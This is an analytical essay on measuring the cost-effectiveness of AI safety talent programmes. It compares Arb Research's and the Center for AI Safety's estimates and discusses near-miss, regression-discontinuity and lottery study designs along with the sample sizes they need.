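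Another commenter objected that a grantmaker's task is to find the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. A funder can reasonably back MATS because it looks better than the alternatives, without knowing whether it added ten researchers or a hundred. The funder also chose the grant, so a finding that it had little effect would reflect badly on the funder's judgement.

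In a published review of a round of grants for careers programmes, Coefficient Giving estimated that each dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit, based on estimates for about 85% of the recommended grants, weighted by funding. This is a forecast for a whole set of grants, many of them outside AI safety, so readers can't use it to judge any one fellowship. In the same review, Coefficient Giving noted that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

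A funder may have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation private. The evaluation could contain frank comments about named people, and applicants who knew exactly what the funder measured could tailor their reports to it. The funder could still publish its method, the response rates and a range for the number of added researchers. One participant in the discussion asked Coefficient Giving to release at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million.

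ML4Good, which was not among the 17 programmes, had written an impact assessment for a funding application and published it after the audit prompted it to. ML4Good says the assessment gives the survey's response rate, estimates outcomes for people who did not answer, and lists its caveats. The staff chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni, but not before the cohorts ran. They have no comparison group yet but aim to follow up rejected applicants from their next cohort. They also published a cost per outcome that includes staff and overheads as well as the direct costs of each camp.

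## Estimates of cost per researcher

The two most complete public estimates of what it costs to add researchers to AI safety are more than two years old. Arb Research, a research consultancy, published an assessment of AI Safety Camp in January 2024 that counted people. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that promotes safety research, instead tried to measure how much useful research each programme leads to, in a set of models that includes *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023).

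### What AI Safety Camp spent on each new researcher

Arb surveyed the camp's past participants and traced their careers. It counted people as new researchers if they had become AI safety researchers and plausibly would not have done so without the camp. It concluded that 5 to 10% of participants met this definition, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

The cost per new researcher is the cost per participant divided by the share of participants who become new researchers. Arb's figures therefore imply that the camp spent about $1,500 per participant if the share was 5%, or $1,200 if it was 10%. AI Safety Camp says that 251 people took part in its first eight editions, so these shares correspond to between 13 and 25 new researchers over five years. With so few people, misjudging a handful of careers would change the result considerably.

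The cost also depends on which version of the camp a donor pays for. In its 2024 fundraising, the camp offered a budget version for $58,000, with two organisers and no stipends, and a normal version for $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. The table applies Arb's shares to both. The figures are based on 130 people attending the budget version, as in the ninth edition, and 165 attending the normal version, which is the organisers' guess.

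| | Cost per participant | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Arb's figures | $1,200–$1,500 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| Budget version | $450 | $8,900 | $4,500 |
| Normal version | $1,900 | $38,000 | $19,000 |

The budget version has a low estimated cost per researcher, but the organisers had planned no support for teams once their projects were under way, which might reduce the share who become researchers. They had also run the ninth edition without funding and said they could not afford to do so again.

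Participants also contribute many unpaid hours. A member of one team recalled working about ten hours a week, which is 120 hours over 12 weeks. Arb's shares imply one new researcher for every 10 to 20 participants, so each new researcher takes between 1,200 and 2,400 participant hours. Participants learn and produce some research in that time, but budgets leave it out, and it amounts to roughly a year of full-time work per new researcher.

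### If half of them would have entered anyway

Arb's 5 to 10% already excludes people it thought would have entered the field without the camp. But that judgement relies partly on participants' own reports, so the share could be too high. If half of the people Arb counted would have become researchers anyway, the cost doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. If employers would also have filled half of the remaining posts with someone equally good, it doubles again to between $48,000 and $120,000.

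Arb compared the camp with grants of about $53,000 that support a person through a year of retraining for AI safety. On Arb's original figures the camp is clearly cheaper, but after the first correction the upper estimate of its cost is slightly higher than the grant. However, the $53,000 pays to retrain one person, whether or not that person becomes a researcher or would have become one without the money. If half of grant recipients would have entered the field anyway, each added researcher costs $106,000, even if every recipient becomes a researcher. The camp is still cheaper if the same correction is applied to both.

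A year's grant can give someone most of the skills they need, whereas a part-time camp may only persuade them to start. One of the camp's organisers said that some participants go on to MATS, and named Hobbhahn as an alumnus. For people who take that route, the camp's $12,000 to $30,000 covers only the first part of their training. In Summer 2026, MATS's stipend and computing budget alone came to $27,000 per fellow, so the full cost of training such a researcher could easily be at least double the camp's figure.

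### The quality and independence of the camp estimate

A commenter on the camp's funding appeal objected to counting researchers at all, because a few people may do most of the valuable work. The commenter looked for papers from recent camps and found only two from 2022 or later, neither at a leading conference. The organisers replied that the camp exists to train people, so most of its value comes from what alumni do later. They agreed that exceptional alumni matter, but were unsure how many would have succeeded without the camp. They had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni for a second report.

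Past participants were more enthusiastic. One said there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher without the camp, and thought that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. These comments are some evidence that the camp reaches people who later do well, but like Coefficient Giving's surveys, they do not show how often participants succeed. One participant in the previous edition had told the organisers they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

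The camp may also have changed too much for its past results to predict those of the next edition. Habryka assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and recommended against funding it, though he still thought the fund's earlier grants to the camp had been good. The camp had come to rely more on research leads, who propose a project and recruit a team for it, and he thought the new leads were markedly worse than those of earlier years.

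An organiser defended the change by arguing that it lets the camp grow. Leading a project one has planned is easier than mentoring in general, so the camp can draw on many people who would never be MATS mentors. The organiser also argued that the camp's lower bar lets in people whom selective programmes overlook. If so, a larger share of its successes may be people who had no other way into the field, which would support Arb's estimate.

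AI Safety Camp's organisers paid Arb Research for the assessment, though they say they asked for an honest one and did not try to influence it. The main evaluator had no connection with the camp, but a colleague had taken part in early editions. One commenter thought the payment mattered a lot because people rarely say strongly negative things in public about whoever is paying them, and an organiser agreed. In a later appeal for its 11th edition, the camp listed Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations held there.

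The organisers' list of successes in the same appeal provides a rough check on Arb's range. It counts 43 jobs that alumni had taken in the field and 10 organisations they had founded. At least 381 people had taken part by then, so the jobs amount to at most 11 per 100 participants. For Arb's upper estimate of 10% to be right, the camp would have to be responsible for nearly all of those jobs, unless the list misses many. It probably misses some, since one alumnus had to tell the organisers about a research grant missing from their records. The lower half of Arb's range still seems more plausible than the upper half.

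### The Center for AI Safety's unit of research

The Center for AI Safety measured programmes in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at their most productive. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY.

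The number of QARYs that a person produces over the 60 years after a programme starts is:

*Q* = *S* × *A* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *R*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *d*(*t*) × *u*(*t*) d*t*

*S* is "scientist-equivalence", the value of an hour of the person's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. The Center set it at 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. *A* is ability. Inside the integral, *h* is the share of a full working year the person spends on research, *R* is the relevance of their topic, *p* is their productivity relative to its peak, *d* is a discount for work done later, and *u* is the chance that they are still in AI. The programme's benefit is the total for all participants with the programme minus the total without it.

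The discount makes research done a year from now count for 20% less than research done today, so 60 years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work done now. The Center argued that the first researchers on a topic influence how fast it grows. For example, it thought that if interpretability had begun a year earlier, the field might have 20% more researchers, and plausibly even 30%. Other people would rather wait, because having more advanced models to study would make later research more valuable.

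This disagreement matters most when comparing students with professionals. According to the introduction to the models, a student may need eight years to finish a PhD. At a discount of 20% a year, six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year done today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, only 0.23 years of that later research would be worth the same.

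### The ranking

The Center modelled four programmes for students and three for professionals. It also modelled two simple alternatives, in which a funder pays either a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five years to study trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI model).

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
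| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize competition for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *One scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *One PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
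| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The top programme appears about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the bottom one. Working through the model's estimate for the social event helps explain how such a ratio arises.

About 300 people attended for more than five minutes. Many were professors, each of whom the model counts as ten scientists, so it treats the group as roughly 670 scientists. The model assumes that the event made each scientist's research slightly more relevant for the rest of their career, by about 0.05 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Over 60 years, that adds up to about 2,100 QARYs. Deductions for later work, lower productivity and people leaving AI reduce the total by a factor of 14, to 150.

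A single professor who stayed for ten minutes therefore adds about two QARYs, at a cost of about $15. A few professors at the event may have changed what they work on roughly as the estimate assumes, but it is very hard to know whether the average one did, because nobody could notice so small a change. The result is proportional to the size of that change.

The Center did not present the ranking as advice to fund only social events. It pointed out that a social event can't use much money, whereas workshops and prizes can. It called the results a starting point for discussion and warned in the introduction that it does not necessarily endorse the numbers.

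### Where the numbers came from

The Center asked people who had worked on the programmes what participants researched before and after, and combined their answers with its staff's judgement of how relevant each topic was. It says it filled in most assumptions second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted them to fit together.

For the trojan competition, for example, the Center assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered already spent 50% of their research time on trojans, and that the competition raised this to 51%. It called this approach "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to help, so the Center tried to make optimistic assumptions about outside programmes when it was unsure, but Atlas still ranked last.

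Atlas ranks low mainly because it costs so much per participant. The model implies about 110 Atlas participants at roughly $80,000 each, compared with about 24 undergraduates on stipends at $2,000 each. An Atlas participant adds about half as many QARYs as an undergraduate on a stipend and costs 40 times as much. The Center likewise found that the professional programmes beat paying a scientist directly mainly because they cost less per participant: $15 for the social event, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the competition, against $500,000 for the scientist.

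When a reader asked how the Center had estimated how many people each event converted to safety work, one of the modellers replied that the ranking of the professional programmes depended little on that estimate. Cost per participant varied about twentyfold between the programmes and average scientist-equivalence about sevenfold, while the effect on people's research varied only about twofold. The reader objected that a workshop that converted 100 times as many people as a social would obviously rank much higher.

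The reader was right to be unconvinced. Cost per participant comes from budgets and rough attendance figures, but the twofold difference in effect comes from the same informal guesses as everything else. The Center's staff had little basis for saying that one event influenced people much more than another, so they gave the events similar effects, and cost determined their ranking. A funder can use the model to see that a programme with a high cost per participant needs a much larger effect on each person, but not to find out whether a particular expensive programme has one.

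The choice of topic can also affect the estimates more than any other assumption. The Center modelled an imaginary competition on preventing AI systems from seeking power, a topic it rated ten times as relevant as trojans. With $15,000 less in prize money, this competition scored 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, 25 times the score of the real competition on trojans. The Center acknowledged that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce results more than a thousandfold apart. Large changes to its assumptions about wages, fixed costs and job prospects changed most results by a factor of three or less.

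### How one scientist can produce 84 research years

Another reader was puzzled that one scientist working for one year could add 84 QARYs, while a PhD student working for five years could add only 8.7. The model assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability in machine learning, would otherwise have done research irrelevant to safety, and uses the funding to work on trojans, a topic valued at ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two factors of ten gives 100, and small deductions for time and productivity reduce this to 84.

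The PhD student is just as able and makes the same change of topic. But in the model, a student's hour is worth a tenth of a scientist's, students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, and later years are discounted. One of the modellers gave the rough calculation as 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount, or 12.5. More exact figures reduce this to between 8 and 9.

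These assumptions make direct funding look much better than it would for an ordinary recipient. A scientist of average ability would add 8.4 QARYs instead of 84, or 17 per $1 million, about the same as the undergraduate summer course. A scientist who would have worked on trojans without the grant would add none. Most grants for AI safety research probably go to people who already want to do it, so the assumption that the grant changes what the scientist works on may inflate the estimate more than the assumption about ability.

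In the other direction, the model assumes that the benefit of direct funding ends on the day the money runs out, but that the effect of a five-minute visit to a social event lasts for a career. If the event changed people's research for only one year, its score would fall from 29,000 to about 6,000. It would still rank first among the real programmes, because it reaches 300 people at $15 each, but by a much smaller margin.

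### Counting people and counting research

Arb's method has the advantage of being based on what real people went on to do. Arb made one large guess, about which of them would have become researchers anyway, and anyone who disagrees can change that guess and redo the division. The Center made dozens of guesses but considered several things that Arb left out, including how soon people start work, how senior they are and whether their topic matters.

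Putting the camp on the Center's scale shows how much these things could matter. Suppose each of the camp's new researchers starts work at once and has a career like those the Center modelled for professionals. The camp's cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher then gives these results:

| What the new researcher does | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Works as a scientist on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness | 140–360 |
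| Works as a scientist on a topic ten times as relevant | 1,400–3,600 |
| Works as an engineer on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness | 14–36 |

In the best case the camp ranks alongside the NeurIPS workshop, and in the worst it is close to the undergraduate summer course. All three rows use the same budget and number of people. A funder who accepted every number in Arb's assessment could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the camp, depending on the kind of researchers it produces.

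Neither method works well outside research. The Center acknowledges in the introduction to its models that a QARY gives no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a fellowship that placed all its graduates in government would score zero. Arb's count of researchers would leave them out too. The camp has hosted projects on copyright litigation, and some of its most useful alumni may be people neither method counts.

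### What has followed

The Center's figures are also out of date. By its own discount, research done in 2026 is worth about half as much as research done in 2023, and the Center would need to reconsider which topics are relevant. For its 12th edition, AI Safety Camp asked for $126,000 to cover basic operations and up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. If that edition attracts about 130 people and Arb's shares still hold, the basic budget works out at $9,700 to $19,400 per new researcher. The appeal does not update Arb's estimate, but supports its case with a list of past outputs and an endorsement from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who would start with the camp if he were to back a talent programme.

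In May 2025, *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* tried to evaluate AI safety organisations the way GiveWell evaluates charities, and asked whether the funding platform Manifund could publish such evaluations regularly. It was based on about 20 hours of work, and would probably have been quite different after 100. That September, a donor asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, whether such an evaluator existed, and commenters said no. One of them, from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, said that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates but offers its advice to people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety.

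ML4Good went further than this by publishing its cost per outcome after the 2026 audit. For the large fellowships, readers can at least work out a minimum cost per fellow. MATS, for example, set aside $27,000 for each Summer 2026 fellow, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff.

| Fellows who would not otherwise have entered the field | Minimum cost per added researcher |
|---|---|
| 50% | $54,000 |
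| 25% | $108,000 |
| 10% | $270,000 |

A former camp participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, which would put MATS at $60,000 to $75,000 per fellow. If so, MATS would cost more per added researcher than the camp even if all its fellows entered the field because of it. To be as cost-effective, MATS would have to produce better researchers or make people who would have entered the field anyway much more useful. The participant thought that MATS had more impact but that the camp was well worth funding at its price.

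## Comparing participants with similar people who were not admitted

An evaluator can compare participants with the applicants a programme turned away, who show what similar people do without it, instead of asking graduates to guess what they would have done. Programmes reject most applicants and keep their scores and contact details. Chris Clay, who compiled the career profiles of fellowship alumni, called counterfactual impact "The Golden Egg" and in January 2024 asked for help finding out how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), found no sign that anyone had taken this up.

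### Following near-miss applicants

A near miss is an applicant who fell just below a programme's admission threshold. In the simplest study, an evaluator waits a year or two, then compares the share of near misses who work in AI safety with the share of fellows who do. The difference estimates the programme's effect on people near the threshold, provided that both groups would have had similar careers without it. The evaluator needs a list of near misses and a way to find out what people in both groups are doing now.

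Selectors try to pick people with better prospects, so the two groups would not have had quite the same careers. Take a made-up programme that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 70. Without the programme, someone who scores 70 has a 45% chance of working in AI safety 18 months later, and each additional point adds half a percentage point. The programme raises everyone's chance by 15 points. If applicants are spread evenly across the scores, the result depends on whom the evaluator compares:

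| Comparison | Admitted, in AI safety | Rejected, in AI safety | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 70–90 with scores of 60–70 | 65% | 42.5% | 22.5 points |
| Scores of 70–80 with scores of 60–70 | 62.5% | 42.5% | 20 points |
| Both groups exactly at the cutoff | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The first comparison overstates the effect by half. One commenter on the audit would still welcome that comparison, as long as the programme used its best rejected applicants. The error usually makes the programme look more effective than it is, so it would be a bad sign if fellows did no better than applicants who were narrowly rejected.

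### Measuring the jump at the cutoff

Regression discontinuity is a way to estimate the last row of the table, even though almost nobody scores exactly 70. The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of admitted applicants, extends both to the cutoff, and measures the gap between them:

*Y* = *a* + *τ* × *D* + *b* × (*S* − *c*) + *e* × *D* × (*S* − *c*)

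*Y* is the chance of working in AI safety, *S* is the applicant's score and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for everyone else. The slope is *b* below the cutoff and *b* + *e* above it, and *τ* is the jump at the cutoff. In the made-up programme, *a* is 45, *b* is 0.5, *e* is 0 and *τ* is 15.

The method assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at the cutoff, and that the lines have the right shape. It fails if selectors raise their favourites' scores from 69 to 70, because applicants just above the cutoff then differ from those just below. An evaluator can check for this by looking for a cluster of scores just above 70 and comparing what the two groups had done before applying. The study needs the score, decision, attendance and later career of everyone near the cutoff.

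Some people decline their places and others get in from a waiting list. Suppose 90% of applicants just above the cutoff take part and 10% of those just below. If the outcome jumps by 12 points at the cutoff, dividing by the difference in participation (0.8) gives an effect of 15 points for people whose participation depended on which side they fell. Statisticians call this a fuzzy design. It needs more applicants because the jump is smaller than the effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

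MATS would be hard to study by comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff. In Summer 2026 it used scores to decide which 804 applications mentors would read, which gives a clear cutoff with hundreds of people on either side, but only 126 of the 804 applicants received offers. If 10% of the people just above that cutoff became fellows, a 15-point effect on fellows would appear as a jump of 1.5 points, and the study would need 100 times as many applicants as one where everyone above the cutoff was admitted. Mentors then ranked people within their own streams, so no single score decided who got in. MATS is better suited to a near-miss study of the 63 people whom mentors ranked but who received no offer.

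### How unstable ratings of promise are

The less accurately a score predicts someone's future, the more alike people near the threshold are, and the less selection distorts these comparisons. Thomas-Walters cites data that a researcher writing as LawrenceC collected on 60 junior AI safety researchers. A senior researcher looked back and compared first impressions of their promise with later ones. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale because rises and falls roughly cancelled out, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37.

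If these changes follow a bell curve and are independent, someone initially rated one point below a colleague has about a 30% chance of ending up rated higher, and someone initially half a point below has about a 40% chance. Thomas-Walters concludes that rankings are informative across the whole pool but close to random near the threshold.

The two strongest performers among the 60 were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, LawrenceC similarly describes being rejected without an interview for OpenAI internships in 2017 and 2018, and argues that interviews, first impressions and work trials are all unreliable.

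The 60 ratings come from one person's memory, and the researchers' later success may have changed how that person remembered their first impressions. Some researchers may also have improved a lot after an accurate first rating. Application scores could be more reliable than these ratings if several people assess each applicant, or less reliable because the assessors have never worked with the applicants.

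Another commenter on the audit ran a hiring round that failed because panel members disagreed about what a strong candidate looked like, and this disagreement wasn't visible in the final scores. The commenter suggested checking how far apart assessors' scores are for the same applicant. Programmes could do this today without knowing about applicants' later careers.

### Holding a lottery near the threshold

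With a lottery, evaluators don't have to guess how scores relate to careers. A programme with 120 places might admit its best 80 applicants outright, put the next 80 into a draw for the remaining 40 places, and follow both winners and losers. On average, the two groups differ only in whether they won, so the difference in their outcomes estimates how being offered a place affects applicants in that band.

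The evaluator must count people who win a place in the draw but decline it as winners. Otherwise, the study would compare the most committed winners with all the losers. The evaluator must also follow the losers as carefully as the winners. The study needs only a record of the draw and of everyone's later career.

Some research funders already do something similar. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes partial randomisation, in which funders use a lottery to choose among proposals that narrowly pass or narrowly fail. Another option is to assign applicants to one of two programmes by lottery. This compares the programmes without turning anyone away, but does not show whether either is better than no programme.

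### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch research council NWO funds recent PhDs through a competition with a strict threshold, so every winner scores higher than every loser. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each round with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
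|---|---|---|
| Applied for NWO's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants, not counting the first grant of €250,000. There was no similar jump between other neighbouring ranks, which is good evidence that winning caused the difference. Yet winning did not lead them to publish more papers or receive more citations. An AI safety fellowship could likewise help its fellows get jobs without making them better researchers, so a study of fellowships should not rely on jobs alone.

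Narrow losers also applied for the mid-career grant less often than winners did, which widened the gap between the groups. A quarter of the losers who applied won the grant. If the winners who applied had succeeded at the same rate, about 15% of all winners would have won one, so their more frequent applications account for roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. Bol and colleagues attribute the losers' lower application rate partly to discouragement. If rejection discourages people, the estimated benefit of admission in a near-miss study includes that harm.

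RoRI repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders, and again found that early winners do better later. But the causal effect was much smaller, with 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers later winning more funding. Many of these programmes had no strict cutoff, and the data did not cover grants from other funders. Still, the difference from the Dutch result is a reason not to apply one fellowship's estimate to all the others.

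### A start-up accelerator in Chile

Start-Up Chile is a closer match for a fellowship. It brings about 100 young companies to Santiago for six months and gives each about $40,000 and shared office space. Some also win places in an entrepreneurship school, which offers monthly meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, introductions to important people, and publicity. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) used fuzzy regression discontinuity designs to study selection into both the programme and the school.

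To study the school, they used the scores that judges gave to 276 companies' pitches. Companies scoring at least 3.6 were about 52 percentage points more likely to get in. The school, combined with the money and office space, increased a company's probability of finding further finance by 21%. It also raised the average amount of finance from about $37,000 to $112,000 and the average staff from 0.9 to 1.8. Among 3,258 applicants to the accelerator itself, there was no evidence that money and office space alone had any effect.

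If the same were true in AI safety, mentoring would matter much more than stipends and desks. But the evidence is thin even for start-ups. Passing the accelerator's cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points, so the 3,258 applicants provided roughly as much information as 90 would if everyone had followed the cutoff. By the same calculation, the 276 pitches were equivalent to about 74. A study of that size can detect only large effects, so statistically significant estimates tend to be too high. Leatherbee also sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

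The study found no cluster of scores just above either cutoff, and companies on the two sides were mostly similar beforehand. Much of the outcome data came from LinkedIn, Facebook and a database of investments. Surveys alone would have been a poor source. One survey got responses from 72% of participants, but a separate survey of all applicants got responses from only 9%.

### Conference attendees in Australia

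Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), who helped to organise an effective altruism conference in Melbourne, surveyed attendees and people on a mailing list who did not attend. They asked the same questions before the event and about six months later, then compared how much each group's answers had changed. This method, difference-in-differences, works even if the groups start at different levels, provided they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

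That assumption was doubtful here, because attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement and non-attendees with 4.9. Many attendees may also have been students, whose lives change faster. The study could have compared attendees with people the conference had narrowly rejected, but did not.

Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed significantly more in one group than in the other. The authors thought this was probably an accident of timing, because some people donate once a year. They could rule out large effects on most measures but had only 78 respondents, after about 42% of each group dropped out. A commenter calculated that the study had a 23% chance of detecting a modest change, such as a fifth of attendees moving up one step on a scale, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance.

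Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested that larger conferences draw lots among about 60 borderline applicants. This would make the groups more alike, but with 30 people in each, the chance of detecting the same change would be only about 19%.

### The study proposed in the 2026 audit

Thomas-Walters wants programmes to begin with applicants they have already scored. Each programme would collect those scores and find out what people on both sides of its admission threshold were doing 18 months after the decision. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety, and the secondary outcome publications. Both are mostly visible on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on rejected applicants answering a survey.

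Programmes would pool their data, because most cohorts are far too small to study separately. Scores from different programmes or years aren't directly comparable, so the evaluator would have to compare applicants by how far they were from the threshold in their own round. Pooling also hides differences between programmes. If one fellowship raises its fellows' chances by 30 points and another of the same size has no effect, the pooled estimate is 15 points, which is wrong for both. If the pooled data still included too few people for a discontinuity analysis, Thomas-Walters would compare fellows with near misses directly.

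Applicants gave their details to get a place and did not agree to have their careers studied. Thomas-Walters says a programme needs either new consent or a written assessment of its legitimate interest in using the data. The analysts should work without names, and the report should not identify anyone. Asking for consent years later could bring back the problem of non-response, since rejected applicants have less reason to reply. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent. Kairos is already building Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about applicants and participants with their consent, which could handle much of the consent and data sharing.

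One commenter distrusted retrospective studies because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommended pre-registration, which means publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. She also wanted the people who classify careers not to know who had been admitted. Someone would first have to remove any mention of the fellowship from fellows' CVs.

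The definition of full-time work needs care because, eighteen months after the admission decision, a MATS fellow who took a 12-month extension may still be on it or have only just left. Counting the extension as a job would give MATS credit for employing its own fellows.

Comparing the two groups at a single date also can't show whether a programme made a lasting difference or only accelerated people's entry into the field. If 60% of fellows and 45% of narrowly rejected applicants work in AI safety after 18 months, but 65% and 63% do so after three years, the programme mostly brought people in sooner. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the time to each person's first role, which would test Kidd's claim that acceleration is MATS's main aim.

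### How many applicants a study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power, with a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. Suppose a share *p*₁ of fellows and *p*₂ of a comparison group of the same size work in AI safety. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

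*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 60% from 45% requires an *n* of 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

A discontinuity design needs more people than a randomised trial because applicants with higher scores are also the ones admitted, which makes the effects of admission and scores hard to separate. If scores are spread evenly and outcomes change linearly with score, it needs four times as many people, even when admission strictly follows the cutoff. The table assumes that 60% of fellows work in AI safety.

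| Comparison group in AI safety | People per group, lottery | People per group, discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 95 | 380 |
| 45% | 170 | 680 |
| 50% | 380 | 1,500 |
| 55% | 1,500 | 6,100 |

ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, so a comparison based on one cohort gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose a study found that 60% of one ARENA cohort achieved the outcome being measured, compared with 45% of 30 applicants who narrowly missed admission. The 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −10 to +40 percentage points, which is consistent with the course having no effect or doubling some people's chances.

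MATS could get an answer fairly quickly from a simple near-miss study. It could compare the 63 near misses from Summer 2026 with the 63 people whom mentors ranked lowest among those with offers. Three cohorts of that size, or one year's worth, would provide nearly 190 people per group. A discontinuity design would need 11 such cohorts, even if mentors' rankings could be turned into a single score.

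A commenter from the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a small study would find no effect and that people would conclude the programme does not work. Another commenter replied that failing to detect an effect does not show that the effect is small, and that weak evidence can still improve a decision when combined with what a funder already believes. Both points are reasons to publish the range of plausible effects, not only whether the result was significant.

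### Objections from mentors and organisers

Kidd's main objection to a lottery is that MATS cannot make its volunteer mentors accept fellows they did not choose, and would upset its most important clients if it tried. Thomas-Walters replied that in a retrospective study, no mentor would have to take anyone they had not chosen. MATS could also run a lottery without overriding mentors' choices, if willing mentors listed more acceptable people than they had places for and MATS chose fellows at random from that list.

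Kidd also argues that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters and MATS should not waste top mentors' time on weaker fellows. The better MATS is at selecting fellows, the more work a lottery would lose. In the earlier example of 80 people drawing for 40 places, about half the winners would have been chosen anyway, so the lottery replaces about 20 fellows. If each of them is 5% less productive than the person they replace, the cohort of 120 loses the equivalent of one fellow's work. If the difference is 30%, it loses the equivalent of six fellows' work.

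The delay is a stronger argument against a lottery. At 40 winners a round, reaching 170 would take five cohorts, and Kidd says MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. If MATS held its first draw for Summer 2027, the last cohort would reach the 18-month mark around the beginning of 2030, which is about when Kokotajlo expects AI to match top experts. A retrospective study would not have to wait, because applicants from before April 2025 have already passed the 18-month mark, and the earliest cohorts can be followed for four years. It could be finished in time to influence how fast programmes grow over the next few years.

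Kidd suggested some quicker measures, such as asking experts to judge fellows' research at the end of the programme or charting the careers of everyone in AI safety. Expert judgements could show whether fellows do good work, but MATS would still need to know what similar people produce without the programme. A career database would be more useful if it included people who applied to a programme but never entered the field.

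These designs all measure the effect on applicants near the admission threshold, but several commenters care more about the few exceptional people in a cohort. Thomas-Walters replied that a funder needs to know the effect at the threshold when deciding whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60. It is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. LawrenceC's data suggest that some of the exceptional people may be among the borderline applicants, but a study would need to be enormous to measure the effect on them reliably.

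Many people find a lottery unfair because one of the best applicants could lose a place by chance. Admitting the strongest applicants outright avoids the worst cases. One commenter argued that a draw among the rest is fair if selectors cannot reliably rank them and the programme explains the rules in advance. The commenter also proposed giving losers a certificate stating that they had been selected for the draw, which would reduce the career advantage of winning. Some people have worried that rejection from conferences makes applicants feel unimportant and pushes them away from the community. Ordinary rejections can do that too, and losing a draw may hurt less.

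### When admission affects the comparison group

Rejected applicants may join another programme. If 30% of near misses do, and they benefit just as much, a 15-point effect shrinks to 10.5 points and the study needs about twice as many people. The smaller number is still the right one for a funder who wants to know what this programme adds to the alternatives. To estimate the effect of a fellowship compared with none, the evaluator can divide 10.5 by 0.7, the difference in participation rates between the two groups, which gives 15 points again. A pooled study would make this estimate easier by showing which near misses of one programme had been fellows in another.

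Fellows and near misses may also compete for the same jobs. If a fellow takes a job that a near miss would otherwise have had, the study records one success and one failure, although the field has gained nobody. A 15-percentage-point effect across a cohort of 120 would suggest that the programme added 18 people to AI safety. If employers would have filled half of those jobs equally well without the programme, it added only nine. Admitting applicants by lottery would not reveal the difference, but asking employers about their runners-up could.
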